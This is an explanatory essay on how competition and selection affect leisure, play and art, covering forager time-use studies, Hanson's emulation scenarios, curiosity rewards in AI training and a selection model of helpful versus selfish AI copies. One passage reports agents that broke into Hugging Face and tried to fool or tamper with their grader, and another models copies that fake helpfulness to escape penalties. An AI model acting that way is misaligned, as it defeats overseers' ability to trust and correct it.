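Skeletons can't show how much leisure people had, so researchers have to study living people. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) compared ten Agta camps. People in some camps only foraged, while in others up to 80 percent of the work outside camp was work other than foraging, mostly farm labor. Comparing camps of the same people avoids many of the cultural and environmental differences that would confuse a comparison between, say, Arctic hunters and Asian rice farmers.

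The researchers recorded what each of 359 people was doing four times a day during daylight, which gave 10,706 observations. The main analysis covered the 142 adults, who spent their daylight hours as follows:

| Activity | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside camp | 17% | 41% |
| Domestic chores | 28% | 20% |
| Childcare | 20% | 5% |
| Leisure | 36% | 34% |

Agta adults had about 30 hours of daylight leisure a week on average, but those in camps that did more farm work had less. According to the University of Cambridge, Agta who mainly farmed worked outside camp for about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who foraged. Dyble and colleagues' statistical model implies that adults in the most agricultural camp had about 12 fewer hours of leisure a week than those in a camp that only foraged. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten camps, and the true difference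 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 24 hours.

The same model implies that women lost about 19 hours of leisure a week, which left them with half as much as women in foraging camps. The loss for men was about 6 hours and was not statistically significant. Dyble and colleagues suggest that women may be able to take on farm work more easily than hunting or fishing, which may require years of experience, and that men may already have been close to the minimum amount of rest they needed. If such a minimum exists, competition between humans could not push leisure below it, although software might need no rest.

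Leisure in this study included sleeping, resting, playing and socializing, so it is unclear which of these farm work reduced. Adults spent 72 percent of their leisure near at least one other adult, and about half of the people they spent it with were not relatives. Dyble and colleagues think this helps people exchange knowledge and skills. If so, leisure has a less obvious function that people would partly lose by working longer.

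*Oil palm and gendered time use* compared two farming sites in Indonesia and gives a better idea of which leisure disappears. At one site, people practiced shifting cultivation, in which hard work alternated with rest. At the other, they worked on an oil palm plantation and felt short of time all year. Women there went home during their official breaks to cook, and gave up leisure in the evening. They saw the loss of breaks and time with other people as one of the main problems.

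### What the Agta cannot show about prehistory

The Agta study compared camps at one time and did not follow any camp as it took up farming. Camps did more farm work if they were near farms and their members wanted the work, and such camps might have had less leisure even without it. The observations also came from a single season, March to August, when the rice fields needed labor throughout.

Agta farming also differs from early farming. Most Agta have no rice fields of their own and work in other people's. Wet rice is probably much more productive than the first crops were, which would make the Agta's farm work less of a burden than prehistoric farming.

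The Agta also get more food from their foraging because they live near farmers. They trade or sell about half of the meat and fish they catch, and a kilogram of meat buys about 1.4 kilograms of rice, which has roughly two and a half times as many calories. Prehistoric foragers with no farmers to trade with might have had to work longer for the same amount of food.

### How long people work in small societies

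The idea that foragers have plenty of leisure goes back to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who in 1966 called them the "original affluent society" and said they worked only two to four hours a day. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, checked his claim against records from eight small societies in Africa, Asia and South America. Between 1972 and 1987, researchers had made 45,019 observations of 863 adults by visiting them at random times and noting what they were doing.

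Men who did no work for the market worked about 45 hours a week, compared with about 55 for men who worked only for the market. Women worked close to 55 hours in either case. The difference among men is a correlation, so market work may not have caused it, and few people in these societies worked mainly for the market. But both men and women worked far more than Sahlins's figure of two to four hours a day.

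Most of the disagreement is about what counts as work. Bhui and colleagues counted housework, food preparation and childcare. According to MIT Sloan, Bhui says some influential earlier studies ignored household labor and food processing. The Agta worked outside camp for about 24 hours a week, within Sahlins's range, but chores and childcare bring their total to about 55 hours, similar to the totals in Bhui's data.

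Foraging may still have been easier than farming. The Efe of Central Africa, the closest to full-time foragers of the eight groups compared, worked less than all but one of the others. But foragers' leisure was limited, so they had less of it to lose by taking up farming than Sahlins supposed.

Farming did not end children's play either. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that children in farming societies generally start work earlier than forager children. But *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* describes Congo Basin children imitating adult work in their play, among both the Aka, who forage, and the neighboring Ngandu, who farm. In both groups, children play less and work more as they get older.

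### Art in societies with less leisure

Farming states produced a great deal of art even though most of their people worked hard. Egypt built pyramids, and Athens held festivals with choruses and plays. Farming made this easier because grain can be stored and taxed, which let landowners collect the kind of surplus that, in Allen's account, supported the first cities.

Most people's leisure can shrink without an equal decline in the amount of art. A mason who spent years on a temple helped produce art, but he may have had less time to sing with his friends than a forager did. The slack periods of the farming year left ordinary farmers time for festivals, where they had some music and dancing.

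These states also competed with each other. If expensive monuments and festivals had been a serious handicap in war, states that spent less on them would probably have conquered the others. Qin may be one such case, since it restricted entertainment and defeated its rivals. But once it had won, it could afford to spend lavishly, and its first emperor had thousands of terracotta soldiers buried near his tomb.

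### The rise and fall of working hours

A second large change in work took place in England before and during the Industrial Revolution. Bhui and colleagues cite research by Hans-Joachim Voth suggesting that working hours rose in eighteenth-century England as people came to depend more on markets. According to the theory of the "Industrious Revolution", people worked longer to buy new goods, their work produced still more goods, and this cycle led to the Industrial Revolution.

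If the theory is right, people gave up much of the lost leisure in exchange for other things they enjoyed, such as tea and sugar, rather than losing it because harder-working families outbred the others. These goods are also luxuries in Wu's sense. But the evidence is uncertain, because the surviving records do not represent the whole population. The historian John Hatcher doubts that anyone will ever measure accurately how much people worked in that period.

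Working hours later fell for a century as modern economies grew, according to Harvard's *Lab Meeting* (2017), a summary of a talk by Bhui. Each hour of work produced more, and people took part of the gain as free time. A society that has given up leisure can therefore get it back, at least while its economy grows faster than its population.

The decline in working hours has not given people in rich countries more leisure than people in small traditional societies. When Bhui and colleagues added 14 industrialized countries to their comparison, men still tended to work longer where more of their work was for the market, while women worked about the same amount everywhere. Paid work is also only part of all the work people do, so someone with a home and children to look after can have little free time even with a shorter working week.

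Competition could lengthen hours again in particular industries. In 2025 and 2026, news outlets reported that some AI companies expected employees to work 72 hours a week, or twelve hours a day for six days. These companies grew fast, but they also had a great deal of money and could hire very able people, so their growth does not show that the long hours helped. A 72-hour week is 50 percent longer than a 48-hour one, but produces no more if tiredness cuts average output per hour by a third.

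Long hours may also serve as a signal that is credible because it requires sacrifice. An employee who stays until nine in the evening shows commitment, and a company that advertises its hours may impress investors. If so, competition would be replacing leisure with another unproductive use of time. To find out whether long hours raise output, a company would have to assign similar teams to different schedules and compare their work over several months, including the mistakes they had to fix later.

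### Hanson's dream time

In rich countries, working hours fell while people had fewer children than they could afford. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this cannot last. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on Overcoming Bias, he argues that modern abundance is a brief escape from selection. He borrows the title from the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australian tradition, because he thinks future people will see our era as a time when delusions shaped history.

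Hanson uses "delusions" to mean false beliefs and values that do not help people survive and reproduce. He thinks rich people can hold such delusions because wealth protects them from their mistakes. He also suggests that humans evolved to devote more to leisure, charity and morals in good times, because the allies and reputation they gained would still be there in bad times. People with that instinct see the whole modern era as a period of good times.

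The argument for why this must end has two steps. The first is about growth:

1. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years.
2. That would multiply income by about 10^3000.
3. By then, our descendants could reach only the galaxy's 10^70 or so atoms.

The limit would arrive long before a million years. Doubling once a century would multiply income by 10^70 in about 23,000 years, and growth of 3 percent a year would do so in about 5,500. Income can keep growing after the supply of new matter runs out, since a better song need not use more atoms than a worse one. But it is very hard to believe that growth could continue at this rate for a million years, because to reach 10^3000, the value people got from each atom would also have to grow by a factor that has almost 3,000 digits.

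The end of economic growth would not make anyone poor if the population also stopped growing, so the second step of Hanson's argument concerns births. He accepts that people in richer nations have fewer children, but points to groups that have kept growing much faster, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong (a people from southern China and Southeast Asia) and the Mormons. He expects such groups eventually to outgrow the economy and lower average income to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

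Hanson is less gloomy than Bostrom about the result. He expects people near subsistence to be basically happy, and compares them to our foraging ancestors, who he says listened to stories and music around the campfire and watched dances, though less often than people do now. The Agta also have leisure time, although many of their children die. As in Wu's model, a return to subsistence would not by itself eliminate art or leisure.

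### Do fast-growing groups keep growing?

A group with large families grows only if enough of the children stay. Suppose couples have nine children, as Hutterite women once did on average, and all of them survive. The group then grows 4.5-fold in each generation, and keeps growing unless more than 78 percent of the children leave. If couples have three children, it stops growing when a third of them leave. Leaving therefore limits groups with moderately large families much more than groups like the early Hutterites. It also slows the spread of large families through the wider population if people who leave have as few children as their new neighbors.

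Birth rates inside the groups can fall as well. The Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons were the best examples of groups that seemed to escape the general decline, but they have partly followed it, and their families have become smaller in recent decades. If whatever lowers birth rates reaches each new group before it becomes large, no group may ever grow long enough to bring back subsistence living.

This weakens Hanson's examples more than his argument, which allows a very long time. A group of a thousand people that grew by 1 percent a year, even after losing those who left, would reach 8 billion in about 1,600 years. One such group would be enough, and selection would favor whichever beliefs and customs kept children in the group and families large. A reader of the essay objected that rulers would limit births once population growth became a problem. Hanson allows for this, but the limits would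 have to hold everywhere and for as long as anyone wanted to multiply.

Even if fast-growing groups took over, the result might not be the drudgery Bostrom describes. Hutterites live in close communities and sing together, and the Mormons have one of the best-known choirs in the world. Both groups grew by wanting children and raising them to stay, and family affection and shared customs probably help with that. Selection for larger families could therefore preserve a good deal of love and music among humans, though minds that could be copied would lack this protection.

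## Exploration and idle behavior in artificial agents

Programs don't inherit a taste for play from parents, so if engineers found that their programs learned better by doing something like playing, that would suggest that play meets a need that learners have in general. Competitors of any kind would then have a reason to keep it.

### A reward for being surprised

Many programs learn by trial and error. They try actions, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. This works badly when rewards are rare. A game character that has to fetch a key, climb two ladders and open a door before scoring a point may never get there by pressing buttons at random. Engineers therefore sometimes add an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching new or poorly predicted situations. In the most common version:

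1. The program chooses an action.
2. A part of the program called the predictor forecasts what will happen next.
3. The program compares the forecast with what actually happens.
4. The larger the error, the larger the bonus, which the program receives on top of any reward from the task.
5. The predictor learns from the error, so the same action earns a smaller bonus next time.

A well-known design by Deepak Pathak and colleagues gives a program a bonus when it fails to predict what happens next. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) explains that a large error shows the program has not yet learned how that part of its world works. In 2017 and 2018, Pathak, Yuri Burda and others tried such bonuses on video games. Even programs that earned nothing for scoring points learned to play many of the games fairly well. One reason is that losing usually sends a player back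 to the start, which the program can already predict, while surviving leads to new scenes. The method suits games because their designers put new scenery behind each success, but it does not suit a job that consists of the same task every day.

Rewarding a program for its prediction errors fails if something can never be predicted. Suppose the error for a room is 100 on the first visit and halves on each later one, while the error for a screen showing random images is always 40. By the third visit the room earns only 25, so the program does better by staying in front of the screen, and it may never leave. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes this "noisy TV problem" and the usual solution, which is to reward the fall in error instead. The second visit to the room then earns 50 and the third 25, while the screen earns nothing. But the fall in error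 is harder to estimate than the error itself, and for this reason rewarding plain error worked better in one recent system the paper discusses.

An exploration bonus that works resembles the object play of ravens, since both fade as things become familiar. The random screen is more like a joke in the theory of Hurley, Dennett and Adams, because it triggers the reward without the benefit the reward was meant to encourage. Engineers treated the screen as a fault and looked for ways to remove it.

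### Curiosity rewards for language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to continue text and then often practice on problems with checkable answers. During this practice, a model can settle too early on one way of solving problems. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this by rewarding a small model for answers that it found surprising. The total reward for an answer was

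r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is the ordinary reward and B is the answer's surprise, the average of −log(probability) over its words. The weight ω sets the importance of the bonus, α scales the surprise, and κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the bonus is capped at 0.5, and ω and α are both 1. A correct answer then earns 1.1 if its surprise is 0.1 and 1.4 if its surprise is 0.4. Wrong answers with the same surprise earn −0.9 and −0.6. The model therefore gains most from correct answers that are unfamiliar and loses most from confident mistakes. The cap keeps the reward for a wrong answer negative, however surprising the answer is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a similar safeguard, a penalty that stops a few very improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward.

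With the bonus, the model's average score on four sets of math problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Its confidence also remained a better guide to whether it was right. The cost was slower progress early in training. The gain also depended on when the bonus ended:

| Bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Falls along a curve | 49.7 |
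| Strong at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6 |

The differences are small and come from one small model, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. But a bonus that never ended brought no average gain, presumably because the model kept trying unusual answers after it had found good ones.

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling this curiosity. The bonus measures how unusual the model's own words are, so it can make the model's answers more varied without teaching it anything about the world. They would reserve the word for agents that predict how their surroundings will respond, choose actions that should improve those predictions, and retain what they learn. An agent studying a new material, for example, would run the experiment that best distinguished its rival hypotheses, instead of testing them in any order. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a coauthor, developed several of the older curiosity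 rewards, so it is not surprising that the definition fits them. Amayuelas and colleagues also name a few recent systems that come close, including AutoDiscovery, which measures how much an experiment on real data changes a model's belief in a hypothesis and rewards the search for large changes.

Sometimes an agent can avoid exploring altogether. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* describes a phone-operating agent that looks up information when it is unsure how an app works. If someone has already explored the app and written down the results, reading them is usually quicker than pressing buttons to see what happens.

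### Agents with nothing to do

In these experiments, engineers rewarded exploration because they wanted better results on a task. Another way to look for something like play is to give agents free time. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six language models three times each, with a memory they could write to and an operator they could message. The instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want."

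In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. One studied how ants find food, invented an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark bad routes, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, but found four bugs by working through the code. In four runs, the agents designed experiments on themselves, such as predicting their own next action. In the other seven, they wrote philosophy, mostly about their own nature. All six runs of two OpenAI models produced projects, while all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

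None of the agents was idle, but the set-up left little room for idleness. A program restarted each agent whenever it finished, and the instructions described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The settings also kept randomness low, which may partly explain why runs of the same model were so alike.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let language models choose their own goals within a potion-brewing game and compared them with 175 people. Players could try to brew any of six potions and had to discover each recipe by trial and error. After 144 choices, they took a surprise test on all the potions. The people received no extra pay for learning recipes, but most tried a variety of potions. The people got 40 percent of their attempts right while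 learning and 64 percent on the test.

Most of the five models behaved differently from people. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free choices but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed this gap, while asking them to act like human participants made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did, but it chose a narrower range of potions. It scored almost perfectly on the recipes it had been free to practice. All these models date from 2025, and Molinaro and colleagues warn that newer ones may behave differently.

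Even if a model explored constantly, that would be weak evidence that exploration has a function. Language models learn from human writing, much of it about hobbies, experiments and the meaning of life. A model that continues such text well will write about these things when someone invites it to, whether or not doing so makes it more capable. Szeider also thinks human training text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did.

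The argument from persistence does not help either, because developers have had little reason to keep or discard a model based on what it does in its free time. Researchers could get better evidence by giving free time to some copies of an agent but not others, then comparing the two groups on new tasks. They could also train two similar models, one with text about play and one without, to see whether the first learned new tasks faster.

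### Selection for usefulness

If an agent's free-time behavior comes from human text, the future of that behavior depends on what developers and customers select for. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this selection differs fundamentally from the kind that shaped animals. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so natural selection gave it internal guides that stand in for the danger of death. For example, a dislike of bitter tastes makes an animal spit out poisonous berries. He counts the brain's systems for curiosity and attachment among these guides.

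A language model doesn't have to find its own electricity or repair its own hardware, and people keep it running because it is useful to them. Heylighen concludes that such a model has no reason to develop the drives of evolved animals, including the drive to dominate rivals. It absorbs human preferences from its training text, but he regards these as acquired habits with no drive behind them.

This argument weakens one route to Bostrom's scenario, since a tool that people select for usefulness is not competing to multiply for its own sake. Humor and art also get modest protection, because a model that tells good jokes will keep telling them as long as customers want them. But the jokes would then depend on a human audience, and Heylighen thinks the model itself feels nothing. The models' own reports can't settle whether it does. When Szeider had the six models rate the agents' experience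 on a ten-point scale, ratings of the same record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model.

The argument's weak point is the step from usefulness to harmlessness. Developers can't select for usefulness directly, so they select for scores that are supposed to measure it. Heylighen accepts that programs can exploit such measures, but he doesn't expect this to produce a struggle for power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that an agent doesn't need an animal's drives to do harm. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

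His premise also holds only while people decide which systems to copy. An AI system that earned its own income and paid for its own hardware would face something much closer to natural selection.

### When selection preserves help for humans

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection might work in that case. A lineage consists of AI copies that share an inherited policy. In each cycle of training and use, a copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or uses a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans. With probability p, the lineage suffers a shared failure, such as a fault in its common software. Humans then restore some copies, choosing a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore copies itself.

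If humans offer nothing except restoration, and s is more than one half, the share of helpful behavior that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

where a is the lineage's own capacity to restore copies and h is the humans' capacity. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of help as insurance. The second is what selfish copies get from human mistakes, and the third is what the lineage can do without humans.

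Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources. If humans always choose correctly and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favors helping 20 percent of the time. A lineage that never helped would grow faster until the first failure destroyed it. If humans choose correctly only 90 percent of the time, the favored rate of helping falls to about 8 percent, and below about 86 percent accuracy it is zero. Even if humans always choose correctly, the rate falls to zero once the lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies as humans can.

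Lo and Zhao find several ways for helpful behavior to erode:

- Lineages may invest in restoring themselves. Once this gives more protection than helping for the same resources, selection switches to it abruptly.
- A growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human assistance, so each copy has less to gain from helping.
- People who take the trouble to reward helpful systems may bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so this habit can die out too.

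Punishing selfish systems also has limits. In one example, genuinely helpful copies win only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a selfish copy's offspring. Selfish copies do better below that range, and copies that fake helpfulness do better above it, because they escape the penalty while honest copies sometimes receive it by mistake. If controls then ended and humans restored copies at random, lineages that used 5 percent of their resources to help would shrink by about 92 percent relative to selfish ones in 50 cycles.

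These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. The insurance result also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently. If they all made the same choice in each cycle, selection would generally favor always helping or never helping. In the model, humans can still die out when the helpful share is small. But the results count against the view that competition must remove whatever slows growth in normal times. They also show how that protection can disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

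### Exploration without play

The same reasoning applies to exploration, although Lo and Zhao don't discuss it. Suppose a lineage uses 5 percent of its resources to explore, and as a result 60 percent of its copies survive a sudden change in their work, compared with 30 percent in a lineage that never explores. The explorers grow faster in the long run if such changes happen at least once every 14 cycles or so. This advantage would favor exploration in software even when it brought no immediate return, which is close to Špinka's idea that play trains animals for the unexpected.

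But software can get this protection without a lasting urge to explore. A young animal's pleasure in play is part of its brain, and no one can remove it when it stops being useful. In the reward that Dai and colleagues used, exploration is one term in a sum, and setting ω to zero removes it. Their best result came from doing this abruptly. Most language models also stop changing once developers release them, so one period of exploration in training can serve every copy.

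A developer could turn the bonus back on whenever conditions changed. This would preserve the main function of play but little that people would recognize as play, as with an emulation that practices only because its employer profits.

Exploration would last longest in work that never runs out of new questions, such as scientific research. Amayuelas and colleagues think agents in such work should eventually choose their own problems, which most current systems can't do because people still set the goal. An agent that chose its own problems would have something like a scientist's freedom to follow an interest. But under strong competition, its owner would have a reason to measure which interests led to useful results and to adjust the reward for the rest.

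## Forecasts of a society of copyable workers, and whether it would be bad

Under strong competition, employers would copy whichever minds worked best, and the copies would have to live and work together. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about an economy of emulations, or "ems", gives the most detailed forecast of how they would live. Hanson expects ems to work extremely hard but still marry, tease each other and sing. He accepts much of the economics behind Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario but disagrees about what competition would remove.

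### What a detailed scenario can show

Hanson assumes one new technology, brain emulation, and uses standard economics, engineering and psychology to work out its consequences. In his scenario, emulations are cheap to make and can run at different speeds, but nobody understands brains well enough to change them much. When he has to choose a number, he takes the most likely value or one that keeps the analysis simple. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

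Hanson expected his book to inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent without that condition (quoted in Alexander 2016, *Book Review*). In the preface to the 2018 paperback, reprinted in Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Paperback*, he claimed at least a 5 percent chance that something like emulations would be the first human-level machine intelligence and that he was mostly right about what would follow.

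Forecasts this broad have a poor record. Hanson's book cites only one precedent that Alexander considers remotely comparable, a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins. Watkins correctly predicted that cameras would send pictures around the world, but Alexander judges only eight of the article's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins also expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander thinks Hanson may be making the same mistake by assuming that competition leads to efficient institutions.

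Adding detail also makes a forecast less likely to be entirely right. Ten independent predictions, each 90 percent likely to be true, have about a 35 percent chance of all being true.

But Hanson's scenario can be informative even if it never happens. Alexander claimed in 2014 that brutal competition necessarily removes love and art. He would be wrong if even one brutally competitive society could keep them. Hanson tries to describe such a society, so his reasons for expecting each activity to last matter more than his exact forecasts.

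### Wages and the choice of whom to copy

As in Bostrom's scenario, employers could copy a trained worker as often as they liked, so pay would fall toward the cost of running a copy. Hanson thinks a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds would be enough to bring almost all wages within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. An article at Econlib calls Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans in recent centuries, but argues that it would apply to minds that employers could copy like software.

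Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, whom Hanson compares to Olympic champions, billionaires and heads of state. He expects them to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and religious, and often married, because such people tend to be more productive today. That link might not hold for ems. For example, if married people do better at work partly because a spouse shares the housework, marriage would not give ems that advantage, because they have no housework.

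In a critical review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, he says, the result would be roughly the opposite of most details in Hanson's forecast.

If employers chose a thousand people to copy out of 8 billion, they would be taking one in 8 million, so if having friends reduced output even slightly, employers might copy only people without any. But if friendship made teams slightly more productive, the same selection would favor sociable people. Caplan's objection therefore depends on whether a personal life makes the very best workers better or worse at their jobs, and neither he nor Hanson has direct evidence about that.

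### Working hours and remembered vacations

Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours of every day they experience. If they slept for eight, they would have 28 hours a week left, close to the 30 hours of daylight leisure that Agta adults have. They also wouldn't need to cook, clean or commute. To imagine such lives better, Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, what people who had worked about 80 hours a week for at least a year had cut back on. People who can stand such hours are unusual, but employers would also choose unusual people to copy.

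Ems would rest when tiredness made it worthwhile. In figures Alexander quotes from the book, each minute of mental work reduces performance by about 0.1 percent and each minute of rest restores about 1 percent. An hour of work therefore requires six minutes of rest, or a little over an hour of rest in a 12-hour day.

Copying could remove most of this rest. Hanson expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies that start work fully rested and end or retire after finishing their task or their day. An em that works half the time still needs hardware all the time, so using rested copies would save about half the hardware. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three.

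But when a spur ends, its experience is lost. In a comment on Caplan's review at Econlib, Hanson points out that workers in many jobs gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. Such jobs would still need longer-lasting workers, who would need rest.

Alexander describes an extreme case in which one em takes a vacation every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, puts them to work for a day and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, but 99.9 percent of the ems are working at any moment. In the two-type calculation, a lineage with these vacations would complete about 999 doublings in the time a rival without them completed 1,000. If happy memories made the copies 0.1 percent more productive, the lineage would not fall behind at all.

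Vacations would then survive competition, although almost no ems would be on one at any given moment. Whether this is a good life depends partly on what counts as one life. Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as a decision not to remember an afternoon. On that view, the work and the vacations belong to a single long life with plenty of leisure. But if each copy is a separate person, a thousand people spend their whole lives working and remember a vacation that someone else took.

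### Love, jokes and songs

Hanson thinks human habits would last mainly because minds are too complicated to redesign. He thinks ems probably wouldn't lose any major human ability, but some inclinations, such as those toward art, sex and parenting, might weaken.

Hanson expects ems to still want romance and lasting couples even though they wouldn't need sex to reproduce. Finding a partner could take less time, because an em could check how relationships between other copies of the same two people had turned out. But he suggests that an employer might deal with a lovesick em by going back to a version saved before it fell in love. Couples would then survive only if employers found them useful or at least harmless.

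He expects friendships to form mostly within teams. In his scenario, employers copy whole teams at once, and in many teams the members socialize mainly with each other until they all end or retire together. Colleagues would try to make their relationships similar to those between other copies, so that they could learn from those relationships. Friends would try to make theirs different, to show loyalty and natural feeling. This would also make a friend harder to replace with a new copy.

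Hanson bases his forecast of em humor on people in stressful jobs today, who swear, insult and tease each other when their team is under pressure. In *Play Will Persist*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that banter and other kinds of play let people build trust, settle their relative status and hint at things they wouldn't say directly. He sees little doubt that early ems would play nearly as much as people have throughout history, since foragers and farmers also lived near subsistence and played a great deal.

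This history is good evidence that poverty alone doesn't end play. It is weaker evidence about the effects of copying, because no forager could skip childhood or replace a tired companion with a rested copy. Hanson offers little assurance about the indefinite future.

Hanson bases his forecast about music on the history of ritual. Overcoming Bias' *Will Rituals Return?* quotes the sociologist Randall Collins, who compares daily life in a medieval community to having Christmas or Thanksgiving several times a month. Hanson thinks rituals declined partly because wealth gave people more privacy and made them value individuality over conformity. If wealth per person fell, rituals might return, and he expects group singing to be one of them. Singing together shows people that they share feelings and can coordinate.

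Some of his reasons apply to ems better than others. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* notes that most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or copies of familiar colleagues, which would encourage conformity. But poor ems wouldn't necessarily lose their privacy, because a private room in virtual reality would take few resources.

Hanson expects that ems would use art less to show off, because they would be poorer and would already know each other well. They could still spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings, since one designer's work would serve any number of ems.

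### Emulations and today's AI agents

Hanson assumed that ordinary AI software would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems arrived. But AI agents already do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

His economic premises fit these agents quite well. A developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it has hardware for. An agent can also start copies of itself that work on parts of a task and end when they report back, much like spurs. Competition pushes the price of their work toward the cost of computing, although a developer whose model is clearly the best can charge more.

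Hanson's psychological premises fit AI agents much less well. He expects ems to fall in love and sing because they would inherit human brains that nobody could redesign. AI agents inherit patterns from human writing, and developers can change their behavior with more training. The book is therefore better evidence about what copying does to wages than about what AI agents would do for fun. In his Econlib review, Caplan thinks Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and other AI, because employers would select docile ems anyway.

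### The joyful worker and the anxious worker

Long hours wouldn't necessarily make an emulated worker miserable. Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* that owners could set an emulation's mood to whatever was most productive, so we can't infer its mood from how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families.

People today are fairly happy. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys with an average answer of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and studies of people's recent moods with an average of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even if people are happy because happiness was useful to their ancestors, it may not be useful to emulations, since what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help a modified worker in virtual reality. Bostrom suggests, for example, that cheerfulness may have evolved to show others that a person was healthy and well liked. An emulation whose employer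 could inspect its mind would not need cheerfulness to show this.

Hanson's more direct reason for optimism is that productive people tend to be happier. But this may be only because success makes people happy. Finding out which mood is best for work would require changing people's moods and measuring their output. The best mood might also differ between jobs, since cheerfulness could help a designer come up with ideas but distract a proofreader.

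Bostrom imagines two extremes for the lives of emulated workers. In one, they work joyfully and eagerly in mountaintop palaces and spring forests, free from illness and dirt. In the other, work feels like running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles, and the next break is death, 49 years away. He also points out that an artificial mind might not need pleasure or pain to motivate it.

Employers could also use fear. Hanson thinks they would rarely threaten ems with pain, since employers in advanced industries hardly ever do so now. Caplan objects in his Econlib review that employers hold back now because free workers would quit. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used pain freely on forced laborers, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed.

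In reply to a related worry about slavery, Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from it. Suppose an em costs 10 units to run and produces 11, and free ems accept a wage of 11. An owner who enslaved one would gain only 1 unit. But if fear made it 20 percent more productive, the owner would gain another 2.2. So low wages would do little to protect ems if fear raises productivity, and Caplan's example of the scientists suggests that it sometimes does, even in highly skilled jobs.

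Bostrom would like emulations to have an "escape hatch" that lets them end their existence if life becomes worse than nothing. Hanson expects that they would usually have this right. But the right would do little to improve conditions if an employer could restart a copy saved before the worker despaired.

### How much would be missing?

Hanson, who regards modern abundance as a brief escape from selection, wrote in 2009 on Overcoming Bias that our near-subsistence descendants "will be basically happy". For the paperback of his book, he declined to say whether he loved or hated the em world, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to fit his values. But he argues in the book that this world does well if judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

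In his 2004 paper, Bostrom calls a world of constant drudgery "radically impoverished" in what makes life valuable, even if the workers are conscious. Much of his disagreement with Hanson is factual, since Hanson's ems have songs and friends and Bostrom's drudges do not. The rest is about whether contentment is enough for a good life. If only pleasure matters, a delighted drudge has a good life. If what matters is getting what one wants, so does a drudge who wants only to work. But if friendship and understanding are good in themselves, both drudges are missing a great deal.

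Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, defends a version of the last view. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that human values have many parts and that losing just one could ruin the future. He compares this to dialing a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which doesn't reach a person who is 90 percent similar. He also imagines a powerful mind with every human value except boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

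Yudkowsky also thinks a good life needs challenge. In an essay on fun, he imagines programmers making a computer game easier and easier until the player only stares at the words "YOU WIN" on the screen. He would replace bad work with better work instead of abolishing work. He thinks the effort and the victory should be real, and that someone should be there to experience them.

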